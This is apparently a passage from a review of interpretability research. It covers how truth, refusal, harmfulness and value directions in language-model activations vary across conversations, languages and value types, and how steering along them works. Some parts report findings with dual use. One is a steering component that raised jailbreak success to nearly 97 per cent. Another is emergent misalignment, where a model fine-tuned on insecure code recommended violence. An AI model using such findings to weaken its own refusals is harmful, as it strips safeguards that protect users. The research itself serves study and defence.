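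Ong and colleagues disagree that overlap with the refusal direction is a useful warning sign. In their experiments, vectors closer to the refusal direction did not increase refusal more. Both groups tested Qwen2.5-7B, but their other models and their prompts differed. Li and colleagues also measured how often deliberate attempts to bypass the models' refusals succeeded, so overlap may be a useful warning sign only for such attempts. A low overlap does not guarantee that a vector is safe.

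Later work suggests that steering doesn't have to weaken refusal. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, searched for a part of each steering vector that weakened refusal but contributed little to the intended effect. In three models, removing this part brought refusal of harmful requests close to or above the unsteered level, while largely preserving the intended effect and adding few refusals of harmless requests. Removing the standard refusal direction helped only a little.

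This is possible because a fixed vector can have an effect along r, the direction for the intended behaviour, and none along u, the direction for refusal, unless the two are parallel. But the engineer has to find the right u, and the standard refusal direction may be a poor guide to it. That direction describes how activations differ between requests, which need not match how the later layers respond to an added vector.

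## Whether truth, ethics and refusal directions hold across contexts

Researchers have tested truth directions mostly by varying the conversation before a question. They have tested refusal directions by varying the kind of request and its language.

### Reading truth from activations

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested whether a direction for truth still holds after a long conversation. Their main model was Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They compiled yes/no questions, half of which had "yes" as the correct answer. Generic questions covered basic science ("Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?") and the model's identity ("Are you a large language model?"). Others concerned the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are conscious experiences).

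The researchers followed each question with "Yes" and, separately, with "No", as though the model had given that answer, and recorded the activation at the answer. They then fitted a logistic regression, a linear readout that outputs the log-odds that an answer is factual, on 90 per cent of the generic questions, keeping the rest for testing.

Their margin score is the readout's output for the factual answer minus its output for the non-factual one, summed over the questions. If the factual answer to a question scores 2 and the other answer scores −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores are swapped, it adds −3. A negative margin means the readout mostly classifies the answers the wrong way round.

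### Opposite day

A short prompt reversed the first readout tested. The user said it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer, and two example questions with wrong answers followed. The readout's margin then became negative on new science questions. An ethics readout, fitted in the same way to questions about right and wrong, also reversed. Both results recurred in Qwen3 14B, though with more noise.

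Gemma's answers had reversed too. Its accuracy on general facts fell from 99 per cent without the prompt to 12 per cent with it. The readout might therefore always have measured which answer the situation calls for, rather than which answer is true. In ordinary conversation, the two are nearly always the same.

In the two-variable model, a readout can combine truth with what the situation calls for. Let v be +1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one, and let c be +1 on ordinary days and −1 on opposite day. The situation calls for the answer with v·c = +1. The model codes truth (v) along A and v·c along G. A readout fitted only to ordinary prompts picks up A + G. On opposite day the coding direction is A − G, so if A and G are perpendicular and G is longer than A, the readout's scores reverse. Fitting the readout to both kinds of prompt moves it toward A.

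In their later experiments on truth, Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the data used to fit the direction. They don't report doing the same for ethics, so the evidence on ethics shows only that a direction fitted to ordinary prompts can reverse when someone tells the model to give opposite answers.

### Conversations, arguments and stories

The improved truth readout still reversed during longer conversations. In one, from a 2024 paper, a person and a chatbot discuss whether the chatbot is conscious. In another, a role play, the chatbot explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The researchers replayed each script as though Gemma had written the chatbot's lines, and measured the margin at different points.

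For questions on the topic of the conversation, the margin started out positive and ended up negative. For generic questions, it stayed roughly the same. Gemma's accuracy changed in a similar way:

| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| The model's identity | 90% | 87% | 63% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | – |
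| Chakras | 78% | – | 0% |

The answer key for the consciousness questions relies on the claim that the model has no conscious experiences, which some people would dispute. The change was larger on the chakra questions, which have less ambiguous answers.

The stable margin for generic facts suggests that the truth direction did not turn much, since the old readout would otherwise have failed on those facts too. Instead, statements about consciousness or chakras moved from one side of the readout's threshold towards the other. A lie detector built on this direction could therefore pass every test on general knowledge and still misclassify statements about the subject under discussion.

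The margin reversed in a similar way when the researchers had Gemma hold the consciousness conversation itself, with nearly the same messages from the user, so replaying a script did not cause the reversal. When they replayed another script, in which two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the model took one side and then the other.

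A single exchange could undo part of the change. The researchers added a message to the chakras conversation telling the model it had been under evaluation and asking it to review its answers, then a reply criticising those answers. The margin for the chakra questions rose substantially but did not become positive. The margin for generic questions unexpectedly fell, although Gemma still answered about 95 per cent of them correctly.

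Stories changed the margin far less than the conversations did. In one test, the user asked for a science-fiction story and the model wrote about a civilisation inside the sun, which barely changed the margin. A story about a language model that becomes conscious, and has the same name as the model under test, had a larger effect.

The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed similar but somewhat weaker reversals, and the 4-billion version showed little reliable change. The smallest model may make less use of a long context, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. These results give no reason to expect larger models to have more stable truth directions.

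### The same push with opposite effects

These readouts use activations from after the answer has appeared, which is too late to influence it. For steering, Lampinen and colleagues fitted a separate direction to activations at the token just before the answer to predict whether the answer was "yes". They again fitted it on generic questions, with and without the opposite-day prompt.

With no earlier conversation, adding this direction made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" to the questions about chakras and about consciousness. After the chakras conversation, adding it made Gemma more likely to answer "no" to the chakra questions. After the consciousness conversation, adding it still made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" to the consciousness questions.

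In the notation used for small pushes, r_c·v was positive before the chakras conversation and negative after it. No positive strength of this vector could have the intended effect at both points. A different vector might work at both, unless the two r_c vectors point in exactly opposite directions. Curvature can also reverse the effect of a push that is too strong, so the result does not prove that r_c changed enough to flip the sign of r_c·v.

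This is still direct evidence that a fixed vector can reverse its effect within one conversation. But the evidence comes from only one of two conversations, and from a vector for saying "yes", which is quite different from a vector for honesty.

### Role play and belief

Lampinen and colleagues think the activations more likely reflect the role the model is playing than a lasting change in what it knows or believes. In the two-sided argument, the activations reversed with every message, which a change in knowledge would be unlikely to do. Stories had only a weak effect, which also fits this explanation because the model narrates events without speaking as one of the characters.

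The opposite-day control does not settle what the readout measures. The speaker on opposite day gives answers that everyone knows are wrong, whereas the character in the chakras conversation means what it says. A direction for "what the current speaker sincerely holds to be true" would therefore pass the opposite-day control and still give the opposite result in the chakras conversation.

If the truth direction represents what the model's current character believes, it might be stable across contexts, just as an Othello-playing model has a stable direction for "mine" but not for "black". But this would be little help to an engineer who wants true answers, because pushing the model towards those beliefs could reinforce the character's mistakes.

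The researchers acknowledge that they tested only a few conversations and concepts, since each conversation needs its own set of questions. Asking a question might also change the role the model is playing. Because the truth readouts and the steering direction come from different tokens, the steering result does not show that the truth direction itself affects Gemma's answers.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

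In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in the activations of chat models largely governed whether they refused harmful requests. Models also refuse requests for many other reasons, and in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues examined whether the same direction governs those refusals too.

The researchers assembled 11 sets of prompts from four benchmarks. Several sets contained dangerous or otherwise inappropriate requests, such as those for hate speech, help with a crime or professional advice the model is not qualified to give. In others, the user asked for something the model could not do, treated it as a person, left out necessary information or asked a question with no definite answer. One set tested over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. For each set, they computed a difference of means from 32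 prompts that called for a refusal and 32 harmless ones.

In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these refusal directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for impossible or incomplete requests.

Joad and colleagues then added each direction to the activations of Gemma, a Llama model and a Qwen model. They used 200 test prompts, half harmful and half harmless, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each group. At the main steering strength, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92 per cent of the harmful prompts and 93 per cent of the harmless ones. Results in the other two models were mostly similar, but the direction for incomplete requests had almost no effect in Qwen.

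Differences between directions are hard to see once a model refuses nearly everything, so weaker steering of Gemma gives a better comparison. The table shows the range across directions. "Non-safety" refers to the four directions from requests that were impossible, incomplete, indefinite or addressed to a person.

| Directions | Strength | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
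| Non-safety (4) | 30 | 91–96% | 38–40% |
| Non-safety (4) | 60 | 94–100% | 47–71% |
| Safety and over-refusal (7) | 30 | 95–99% | 56–82% |
| Safety and over-refusal (7) | 60 | 99–100% | 96–100% |

At the same strength, the safety directions caused many more needless refusals than the non-safety directions. But the non-safety directions at strength 60 had roughly the same effect as the safety directions at strength 30. This fits the researchers' conclusion that all the directions give a nearly identical trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. The directions differ in the strength needed to reach a given point on that trade-off.

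The directions also differed in the wording of the refusals they produced. In Gemma, the direction from prompts that treat the model as a person produced only refusals that cited the model's limitations, such as having no body. The direction from incomplete prompts mostly produced replies that the request was unclear, while most safety refusals called the request harmful or unethical. These results come from 25 prompts for each direction. The pattern was weaker in Llama and Qwen, where the direction from prompts that treat the model as a person most often produced ordinary safety refusals.

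### How different directions can drive one behaviour

Suppose a model's tendency to refuse depends on only one direction, r. Then only the part of each refusal direction along r affects whether the model refuses, as with the vectors that Braun and colleagues built from different types of prompt. The rest of each refusal direction could still affect how the model refuses, for example whether it mentions the law or its lack of a body.

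Suppose also that every refusal direction has a cosine of s with r, and that their remaining components are perpendicular to one another. The cosine between any two directions is then s², so cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 correspond to s between 0.63 and 0.77. Each direction would therefore have about two-thirds to three-quarters of the effect of r, even though the directions differ considerably from one another. In this account, the later layers are a shared readout that responds mainly to what the directions have in common.

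Joad and colleagues looked for that common part with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to approximate each activation as a sum of a few active features, which are directions from a large dictionary. Theirs had 16,384 features. For each kind of refusal, they ranked the features by how much more often each was active when the model refused harmful prompts than when it answered harmless ones.

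In Gemma, the lists of the top 1,000 features for each of the 11 kinds had between 878 and 893 features in common, depending on the layer. Others appeared on only one or a few lists and matched particular styles or subjects, such as short "I don't understand" replies or legal disclaimers.

The overlap probably exaggerates how much the kinds of refusal share. Lists of 1,000 may include many features that barely distinguish refused prompts from answered ones, and ten of the 11 sets drew on the same pool of harmless prompts. Steering gives better evidence. When the researchers steered Gemma with the average direction of the ten highest-ranked features for one kind of refusal, refusal and over-refusal generally rose together, as before. Randomly chosen features had much weaker effects.

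Some of the features themselves seem to have mixed selectivity. Joad and colleagues used GPT-4 to label features from the prompts that activated them most. Given examples from all the sets, GPT-4 associated one feature with requests that lack a necessary input, but given only the prompts about crime, it associated the same feature with malware and the exposure of private information.

The 11 directions were much less interchangeable when the researchers suppressed them instead of adding them. In Qwen, suppressing a direction removed between 1 and 74 per cent of refusals, depending on the direction. A shared readout can explain why adding different directions has the same effect, but the signals that normally reach it may still be partly separate.

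### Small samples lower the cosine

Two directions can also look different because researchers estimated them from too few examples. Each estimated direction is the true difference of means, d, plus an error. In a space with thousands of dimensions, independent errors are usually almost perpendicular to each other and to d, so they make the estimated directions less similar. The expected cosine between two independent estimates of the same direction is roughly

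R = |d|² / (|d|² + σ²/n)

where n is the number of prompts in each group and σ² is the total variance of the activations, added up over all the coordinates and both groups. If σ² is 32 times |d|², then R is 0.5 with 32 prompts per group and 0.91 with 320. With the smaller samples, two contexts that share exactly the same direction would appear to have directions 60 degrees apart.

For two different directions with reliabilities R₁ and R₂, the measured cosine is about √(R₁R₂) times the true cosine, so dividing by this factor roughly corrects it.

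Joad and colleagues estimated each direction repeatedly from different samples of 32 prompts per group. Estimates for the same kind of refusal had an average cosine of at least 0.97. Correcting for sampling noise would raise a measured cosine of 0.5 between two kinds only to about 0.52. The smallest sets had about 50 prompts, so their samples overlapped, which makes the estimates look somewhat more reliable than they are. Even so, small samples explain little of the difference between the directions for different kinds of refusal.

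### Cones of directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of by averaging activations. They adjusted the directions until they controlled refusal with few side effects.

The search found cones of such directions, with up to five dimensions, in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models tested. A cone contains every weighted sum of its basis vectors in which the weights are non-negative and not all zero. In a plane, for example, the cone with basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) is the quarter in which neither coordinate is negative. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the directions in a cone worked poorly, but this effect was weaker in larger Qwen models.

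Refusal can depend only on a single readout direction, r, even when adding any vector from a cone with several dimensions raises it. For example, five perpendicular basis vectors can each have a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with r, so adding any vector from their cone raises refusal.

Stronger evidence for several refusal mechanisms comes from how the directions interact. Perpendicular directions can still affect each other because later layers are nonlinear. When Wollschläger and colleagues suppressed one refusal direction, the activations in later layers also changed along a perpendicular one. They therefore searched for directions where suppressing one barely changed the activations along the others at any layer, a property they call representational independence.

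Several directions passed this stricter test and still influenced refusal, though their influence declined as the researchers added more of them. In Gemma 2 2B, intervening on several directions at once had a larger effect than intervening on one. These results are hard to explain if refusal depends on only one direction throughout the model. But the researchers optimised all the directions towards the same example answers, which may have limited how distinct the mechanisms could be.

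### Harmfulness and refusal

Judging that a request is harmful is different from refusing it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for the harmfulness judgment in activations at the last token of the user's request, and for refusal in activations at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the formatting after the request.

Zhao and colleagues separated harmfulness from refusal by looking at the model's mistakes, when it accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. Activations for accepted harmful requests were closer to those for other harmful requests at the end of the request, but closer to those for other accepted requests at the end of the full prompt. The first position therefore gives a direction for harmfulness and the second a direction for refusal. In Llama 2, the cosine between the two directions was only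 about 0.1.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals alone would not distinguish the two. The researchers therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a request to make a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request to make a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No".

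The refusal direction thus pushed the model towards "No" whether or not that was the right answer. It seems to act partly on particular words, like the function vectors whose effect stayed tied to the same label. In a discussion of their results, Zhao and colleagues agreed that the direction may work shallowly, by directly eliciting refusal words.

*HARC* (2026) reports that the harmfulness and refusal directions each stay aligned between the prompt and the response. It also reports that the two directions are nearly perpendicular to each other, but this result comes from the layer where they differ most, so it does not describe the typical layer.

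Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions varied between categories of risk, while refusal directions were more consistent. *Harmfulness directions in Olmo* reports that the directions for different kinds of harm in Olmo 3 7B did not converge to a single direction, although they shared a structured space. These findings suggest that models represent kinds of harm in partly different ways, then combine them into a more uniform decision to refuse. An engineer who wants a model to judge harm better, rather than just refuse more, would have to work with the harmfulness directions, which are less consistent.

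### Refusal in other languages

Translating a request changes almost every token but keeps most of the meaning, so it is a good test of whether a direction depends on context. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages. In three models, the refusal directions for different languages were approximately parallel.

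Adding the English refusal direction to Gemma 2 9B reduced its compliance with harmful requests to zero in most of the languages tested. German and Thai directions worked about as well. The exception was Yoruba, in which steering reduced compliance from 58 to 28 per cent.

Without steering, models could refuse less reliably outside English even when the refusal directions were parallel across languages, because they separated harmful from harmless requests less clearly. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, describe refusal as a threshold. Suppose a model refuses when the score along its refusal direction exceeds 1, and a harmful request scores 3 in English but only 0.8 in translation. The model refuses only the English version, although the direction is the same in both languages. Steering that adds a fixed 0.5 to the score would restore the refusal.

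Ifebi and colleagues found less agreement across languages for harmfulness directions than for refusal directions. The English harmfulness directions were 40 to 65 degrees from those of languages with plenty of training data and close to 90 degrees from those of languages with the least. These angles may overstate the disagreement because they were computed from readout weights, which can differ even when the difference between the means is the same.

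Ifebi and colleagues also fitted a refusal cone with five basis directions to the activations. Only the first direction separated harmful from harmless requests well in many languages other than English, and it failed in the languages with the least training data. For most of the other directions, the average separation was close to zero or slightly reversed. The extra dimensions of a cone found mainly in English may therefore be of little use in other languages, although the researchers did not test this by steering.

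Yoruba was the only clear case of a low-resource language in Wang and colleagues' study. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) tested three more, Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5 14B. The table shows how often the model complied with harmful requests before and after adding the English refusal direction. The last column gives the change in log-odds.

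| Language | Before | After | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24% | 1% | −3.4 |
| Bashkir | 88% | 41% | −2.4 |
| Tajik | 92% | 43% | −2.7 |

The English refusal direction reduced compliance in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Ivanova concludes that it has a limited ability to produce refusals in Bashkir and Tajik, but much of the remaining compliance reflects the fact that the model started out far more compliant in those two languages. In log-odds, the effect there was about 70 to 80 per cent as strong as in Belarusian. Even that difference is uncertain, because rounding alone could put the Belarusian figure anywhere from −3.0 to −4.1.

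Transfer the other way was much worse, although the Belarusian refusal direction did control refusal in most of the other languages. The Bashkir and Tajik directions did not reliably control refusal in any language, including their own. Ivanova suggests these two directions are too weak or noisy, which is plausible because the model rarely refused in those languages.

At layer 30, where Ivanova extracted the English direction, the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to it (cosine −0.01). The similarity peaked at around layers 35 to 40 for Bashkir and 20 to 25 for Tajik. Changing the language may therefore change the layer at which a refusal signal appears, and comparing directions at only one layer can make a refusal direction seem missing or unrelated when it is not. These results come from one model and machine translations that Ivanova checked without being a native speaker of any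 of the three languages.

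## How directions for different values overlap in language models

Steering a value is harder if its direction changes with context. Two values may also share a direction, so that steering one changes the other, even if every direction is stable across contexts.

Suppose that, in every context, a model represents how moral an action is along (1, 0) and how expensive an object is along (0.6, 0.8). Both directions have length 1, and their cosine is 0.6. A sentence with moral value m and price e then gives the activation m·(1, 0) + e·(0.6, 0.8). A readout along the price direction gives e + 0.6m, so describing a more moral action raises the object's price score. Adding the moral vector to the activation also raises that score by 0.6. This happens even though the activation has no interaction term and each variable has a parallelism score of 1.

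Counting mixed neurons does not reveal this kind of overlap. For example, two neurons with responses v + c and v − c are both mixed, but together they code v along (2, 2) and c along (2, −2), which are perpendicular.

### Moral, grammatical and economic value

Cho, Li and Leshinskaya's *Value Entanglement* (2026) tested whether language models distinguish moral, grammatical and economic value. They wrote sentences about 17 actions, from donating a kidney to a stranger to selling fake cancer medicine. In one set, each action appeared in four versions with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. In the other, each appeared in four versions with a background object at a different price, such as a $25 Casio or a $7,500 Omega on a nurse's wrist. Every action appeared at every level, so its moral value was uncorrelated with the grammar or the price. People who rated the first set judged morality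 and grammar almost independently, with a correlation of only 0.05 between the two ratings.

The researchers then asked open and closed models for ratings from −10 to 10. The table shows how strongly five models' ratings correlated with the right standard (people's grammar ratings or the retail price) and with people's moral ratings, which should have been irrelevant.

| Model | Grammar ratings: right standard | Grammar ratings: morality | Price ratings: right standard | Price ratings: morality |
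|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

When rating the grammar of two correct sentences, Qwen 2.5 7B gave −3.77 to one about abandoning one's children at a rest stop and 9.29 to one about paying for clean water. Large closed models did not mix the kinds of value this way, but morality did affect the price ratings of smaller closed models such as GPT-5.4 nano.

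The grammar result is more convincing than the price result. Donating a kidney or committing fraud has economic consequences of its own, so the action could reasonably affect a model's answer if the model interpreted the price question as covering the whole sentence. There is no similar reason for the action to lower the grammar rating of a correct sentence.

The confusion was one-way. All five models' moral ratings correlated at least 0.97 with people's moral ratings and close to zero with grammar and price. Overlapping directions do not explain this by themselves, because the cosine between two directions is the same both ways. In the example above, the moral readout gives m + 0.6e, so price contaminates it just as morality contaminates the price readout. But a difference in how much the two variables vary could produce the asymmetry. If m varies five times as much as e across the sentences,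 the price readout correlates 0.95 with morality, while the moral readout correlates only 0.12 with price. Morality may vary more here because the actions are extreme and the watch is in the background. If so, sentences with dull actions and striking prices might show the opposite pattern.

### Where the overlap comes from

Cho and colleagues argue that superposition does not cause this overlap, though it is an obvious candidate because features that outnumber the dimensions must overlap. The correlation between a model's moral and grammatical ratings was unrelated to its number of parameters (0.03) or the width of its residual stream (−0.05), and the results for price were similar. If too few dimensions were the cause, the correlation should be weaker in wider models. This is reasonable evidence but not conclusive, since a wider model may also represent more features.

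Cho and colleagues also considered whether the models rated text lower just because it was unusual, since crimes and grammatical errors are both rare. When they chose sentences that were equally predictable to Qwen 2.5 7B at each level of grammaticality, the correlation between its moral and grammatical ratings was still 0.40. The overlap also doesn't require training on human feedback, because it appeared in the activations of models trained only to predict text. They suspect that it comes from language, because people use "good" to describe deeds, sentences and bargains.

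Inside the models, the overlap changed with depth. The researchers computed a difference-of-means vector for each kind of value and measured each sentence's position along it. In Qwen 2.5 7B, positions along the moral and economic vectors had a correlation of 0.37 at layer 9 and −0.80 at layer 17. The correlation also went from positive to negative in two other models. A vector's side effects at one layer may therefore be a poor guide to the effects of the same kind of vector at another.

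### Flipping the moral component

To find out whether the moral direction influences the other ratings, Cho and colleagues changed the activations while the model gave its answers:

h → h − 2(h·m)m

Here m is the moral direction, scaled to length 1. Subtracting (h·m)m from h once would remove the moral component, and subtracting it twice reverses that component. They chose the reversal because removing the component did not reliably affect moral ratings. Unlike in fixed steering, the change depends on h.

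At the best layer, this raised the correlation between Qwen 2.5 7B's economic ratings and actual prices from 0.20 to 0.55. Grammar ratings also improved at some middle layers, while ratings of unrelated properties such as animal size did not change consistently. Moral ratings got worse, as expected.

These results show that the moral direction affects judgements of price, but a simple model of two overlapping directions does not predict the repair. In the example, removing the moral component once changes the price score from e + 0.6m to 0.64e, which has no moral term. Reversing the component gives 0.28e − 0.6m, where the moral term has the opposite sign and is larger relative to e than it was originally. Perhaps later layers put moral information back, and the reversal offsets it. Either way, an engineer could not have worked out the right correction from the cosine alone.

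### The circle of human values

Overlap between moral values is harder to judge, because some overlap is expected. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged basic human values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as caring for those close to you and concern for all people, tend to be compatible, while values on opposite sides, such as independence and conformity, tend to conflict.

In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering vectors follow this circle. They used a version with 20 values spaced 18 degrees apart, so the theoretical cosine is 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values a quarter of the circle apart and −1 for opposites. They built 26,428 examples from existing questionnaires and collections of arguments. Each example has a question, an answer that expresses a value and an answer that is neutral about it. They sampled 200 examples per value,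 built vectors with seven steering methods and compared the cosines between the vectors with the theoretical ones.

In the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, which was trained only to predict text, the rank correlation with the theory was 0.46 for difference-of-means vectors and 0.51 for the best method, which uses a sparse autoencoder. In the version trained to follow instructions, these correlations fell to 0.24 and 0.33. Larger models generally matched the circle better. Vectors optimised directly to produce the desired answers hardly matched it, with correlations from 0.03 to 0.12 in the base model, though most of them steered their own target value nearly as well.

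Before computing the cosines, the researchers subtracted the average of all 20 vectors, which can change the results greatly. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but subtracting their average, (10, 0), changes it to −1. The values can therefore form a clear circle even if all their vectors share a large component, and an engineer who adds one of the original vectors to a model also adds that component.

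Part of the circular pattern may also come from the data, because one argument can express several values and so contribute to several vectors. When the researchers favoured examples with a single value label, the correlations fell but the difference between the methods remained.

Steering towards one value also moved the others in roughly the way the circle predicts. The researchers steered towards each value in turn and measured how often the model chose answers expressing each of the other 19. Vectors that matched the circle better raised compatible values more and opposed values less. But these figures are relative, because the researchers first subtracted each vector's average effect and each value's average change. An opposed value could therefore count as suppressed even if it rose in absolute terms.

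### When a side effect belongs to the value

Abootorabi and colleagues treat this kind of transfer as a sign that a vector captures what a value means, while Cho and colleagues treat a similar influence of one kind of value on another as a defect. Both can be right, because morality has no bearing on grammar, but we would expect a model that cares more about equality to become more tolerant too.

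However, the human circle is not a sufficient standard, because it describes which priorities tend to go together in people, and a developer may want a different combination. For example, respect for rules lies next to respect for tradition on the circle, and tradition includes religious customs. A company that steers a model towards following its rules has no reason to want advice that favours those customs.

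Whether two values conflict also depends on the situation. If someone asks what you think of a bad poem, a more honest answer may have to be less kind, so a drop in kindness is an appropriate effect of an honesty vector there. But telling someone honestly when a train leaves doesn't require being any less kind, so it would be a fault if the vector made the tone colder.

This suggests testing a value vector on choices where the target value can change while the second value stays the same, much as the sentences about watches varied the price but not the action. The transfer test of Abootorabi and colleagues does not do this. An answer that expresses tolerance may also express concern for equality, so a model steered towards equality could choose it because of the tolerance or because of the concern for equality.

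### Separating the values of an organisation

The clearest case of a component shared by many values is in *VIAS*, by Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026), who wanted models to follow 21 workplace values, such as confidentiality, integrity and innovation. Each of their scenarios involves several of these values. The obvious way to build a vector for confidentiality is to take the scenarios that involve it, have the model write one response that follows all the relevant values and another that violates them all, and average the differences in activation between the two.

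This gave nearly the same vector for every value. The average cosine between the 21 vectors was 0.94 in Qwen2.5-7B, 0.91 in Mistral-7B and 0.94 in Phi-3.5-mini. Suppose each vector is the sum of a part common to all of them and a part specific to its value, with the specific parts perpendicular to the common part and to one another. A cosine of 0.94 then means the specific part is about a quarter as long as the common part, which presumably represents compliance in general. If the directions that affect behaviour overlap as much as these vectors do, raising one value while holding another fixed would take a vector about 2.9 times as long as raising the first and letting the other change.

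To isolate one value, Mittal and colleagues changed the contrast. For each scenario, they wrote one prompt that listed all the relevant values and another that left out only the target. They kept the pair of responses if a second language model judged that the first followed the target value and the second did not, and that both followed at least half of the others. The cosines fell sharply, though less so in Phi:

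| Model | Average cosine, all values together | Average size of the cosine, one value isolated | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.94 | 0.09 | 384 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.91 | 0.10 | 803 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.94 | 0.45 | 753 |

So how researchers choose examples can create most of the apparent overlap between values. But part of the fall in overlap could be sampling noise, since the 384 pairs for Qwen average only 18 per value. The two responses in a pair also differ much less than a compliant response and a violating one, which weakens the signal.

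### Better compliance without separate control

Mittal and colleagues then used 800 new scenarios to measure how often a model followed every value relevant to a scenario. The "prompt" in the table is a list of those values with an instruction to uphold them.

| Model | No help | Prompt | Steering | Prompt and steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.8% | 67.4% | 62.4% | 69.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.9% | 72.1% | 66.1% | 75.2% |
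| Phi-3.5-mini | 61.6% | 60.5% | 66.2% | 72.6% |

Combining the prompt with steering did best in all three models, but its advantage over the prompt alone was statistically significant only in Phi. These results provide little evidence about whether values can be controlled separately, because the steering used a single fixed vector, averaged over the pairs for all 21 values.

The researchers also tried a simple form of conditional steering, combining only the directions for the values involved in each scenario. Without the prompt, this targeted vector scored 60.2 per cent in Qwen, 65.9 in Mistral and 61.6 in Phi, slightly worse than the fixed vector in the first two and clearly worse in Phi. Targeting may not explain all of that difference, because the targeted vector also weighted the directions by their reliability. Against a fixed vector with the same weighting, targeting helped in Mistral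 and hurt in the other two. With the nearly identical directions from the first method, targeting reduced compliance below that of the unsteered models.

A more direct test measured whether steering towards a value changes compliance with that value more than with the others. For each model, the researchers divided the average change in compliance with the target value by the average size of the change in the others. A ratio well above 1 would indicate separate control. The ratios were −0.53 in Qwen, −0.14 in Mistral and 0.45 in Phi, so steering towards a value slightly reduced compliance with it on average in Qwen and Mistral. Vectors can therefore be almost perpendicular without giving separate control, as one would expect if the direction that distinguishes two responses differs from the one that changes behaviour.

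Language models scored all the responses, and whether a response follows a workplace value is partly a matter of opinion. Two people who labelled a sample of the responses agreed only slightly more often than chance. This low agreement makes small differences in the table hard to interpret, but it is less likely to explain why the target value did no better than the others.

### Values a model has and values it is told to have

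Asking for a value in the prompt may add something to the vector for that value. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) built two vectors for each of Schwartz's ten original values. For the "intrinsic" vector, they gave a model thousands of real user queries with no special instructions, and compared the responses that happened to express the value with those that did not. For the "prompted" vector, they did the same after telling the model to prioritise the value.

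The two vectors for each value partly overlapped. On a questionnaire with a six-point scale, given in five languages, adding the intrinsic vector to Qwen2.5-7B raised the score for its value by an average of 1.74 points, and the prompted vector raised it by 2.21. When the researchers removed the part the two vectors shared, what remained of the intrinsic vector raised the score by only 0.47 points, while what remained of the prompted vector still raised it by 1.62. In free-form answers, the two remainders had similar effects.

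The component shared by each value's intrinsic and prompted vectors recovered the circle, but the difference between the vectors did not, and it seems to have little to do with any particular value. Han and colleagues subtracted the intrinsic vector from the prompted one for each value, and the ten differences had an average pairwise cosine of 0.48. They suspected that the part these differences share makes a model follow instructions more readily. To test this, they added it to models given a harmful request and a system prompt encouraging them to comply. On one set of harmful requests, the attack success rate rose from 13 to 97 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 27 to 89 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B.

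An engineer who builds a benevolence vector by prompting for benevolence may therefore also weaken the model's refusals. The same push towards following instructions might help explain the compliance results of Mittal and colleagues, whose vectors also came from differences between prompts. Their steering helped Phi most when a prompt listed the values, although the prompt alone did not help. A push towards following instructions would have that effect, but nobody has tested this explanation.

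### One direction behind many kinds of bad behaviour

Research on emergent misalignment gives the best reason to think a single direction can matter for many values at once. Emergent misalignment is a model's tendency to behave badly in general after training on one narrow kind of bad example. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model began to recommend violence in answer to unrelated questions.

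In 2025, Anna Soligo and colleagues reported that models trained on different harmful datasets develop nearly the same direction for misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cosines between these directions were mostly above 0.8. A direction from one model could also suppress bad behaviour in another. If that holds generally, the overlap between values would be an advantage, because a fixed vector could reduce many faults together.

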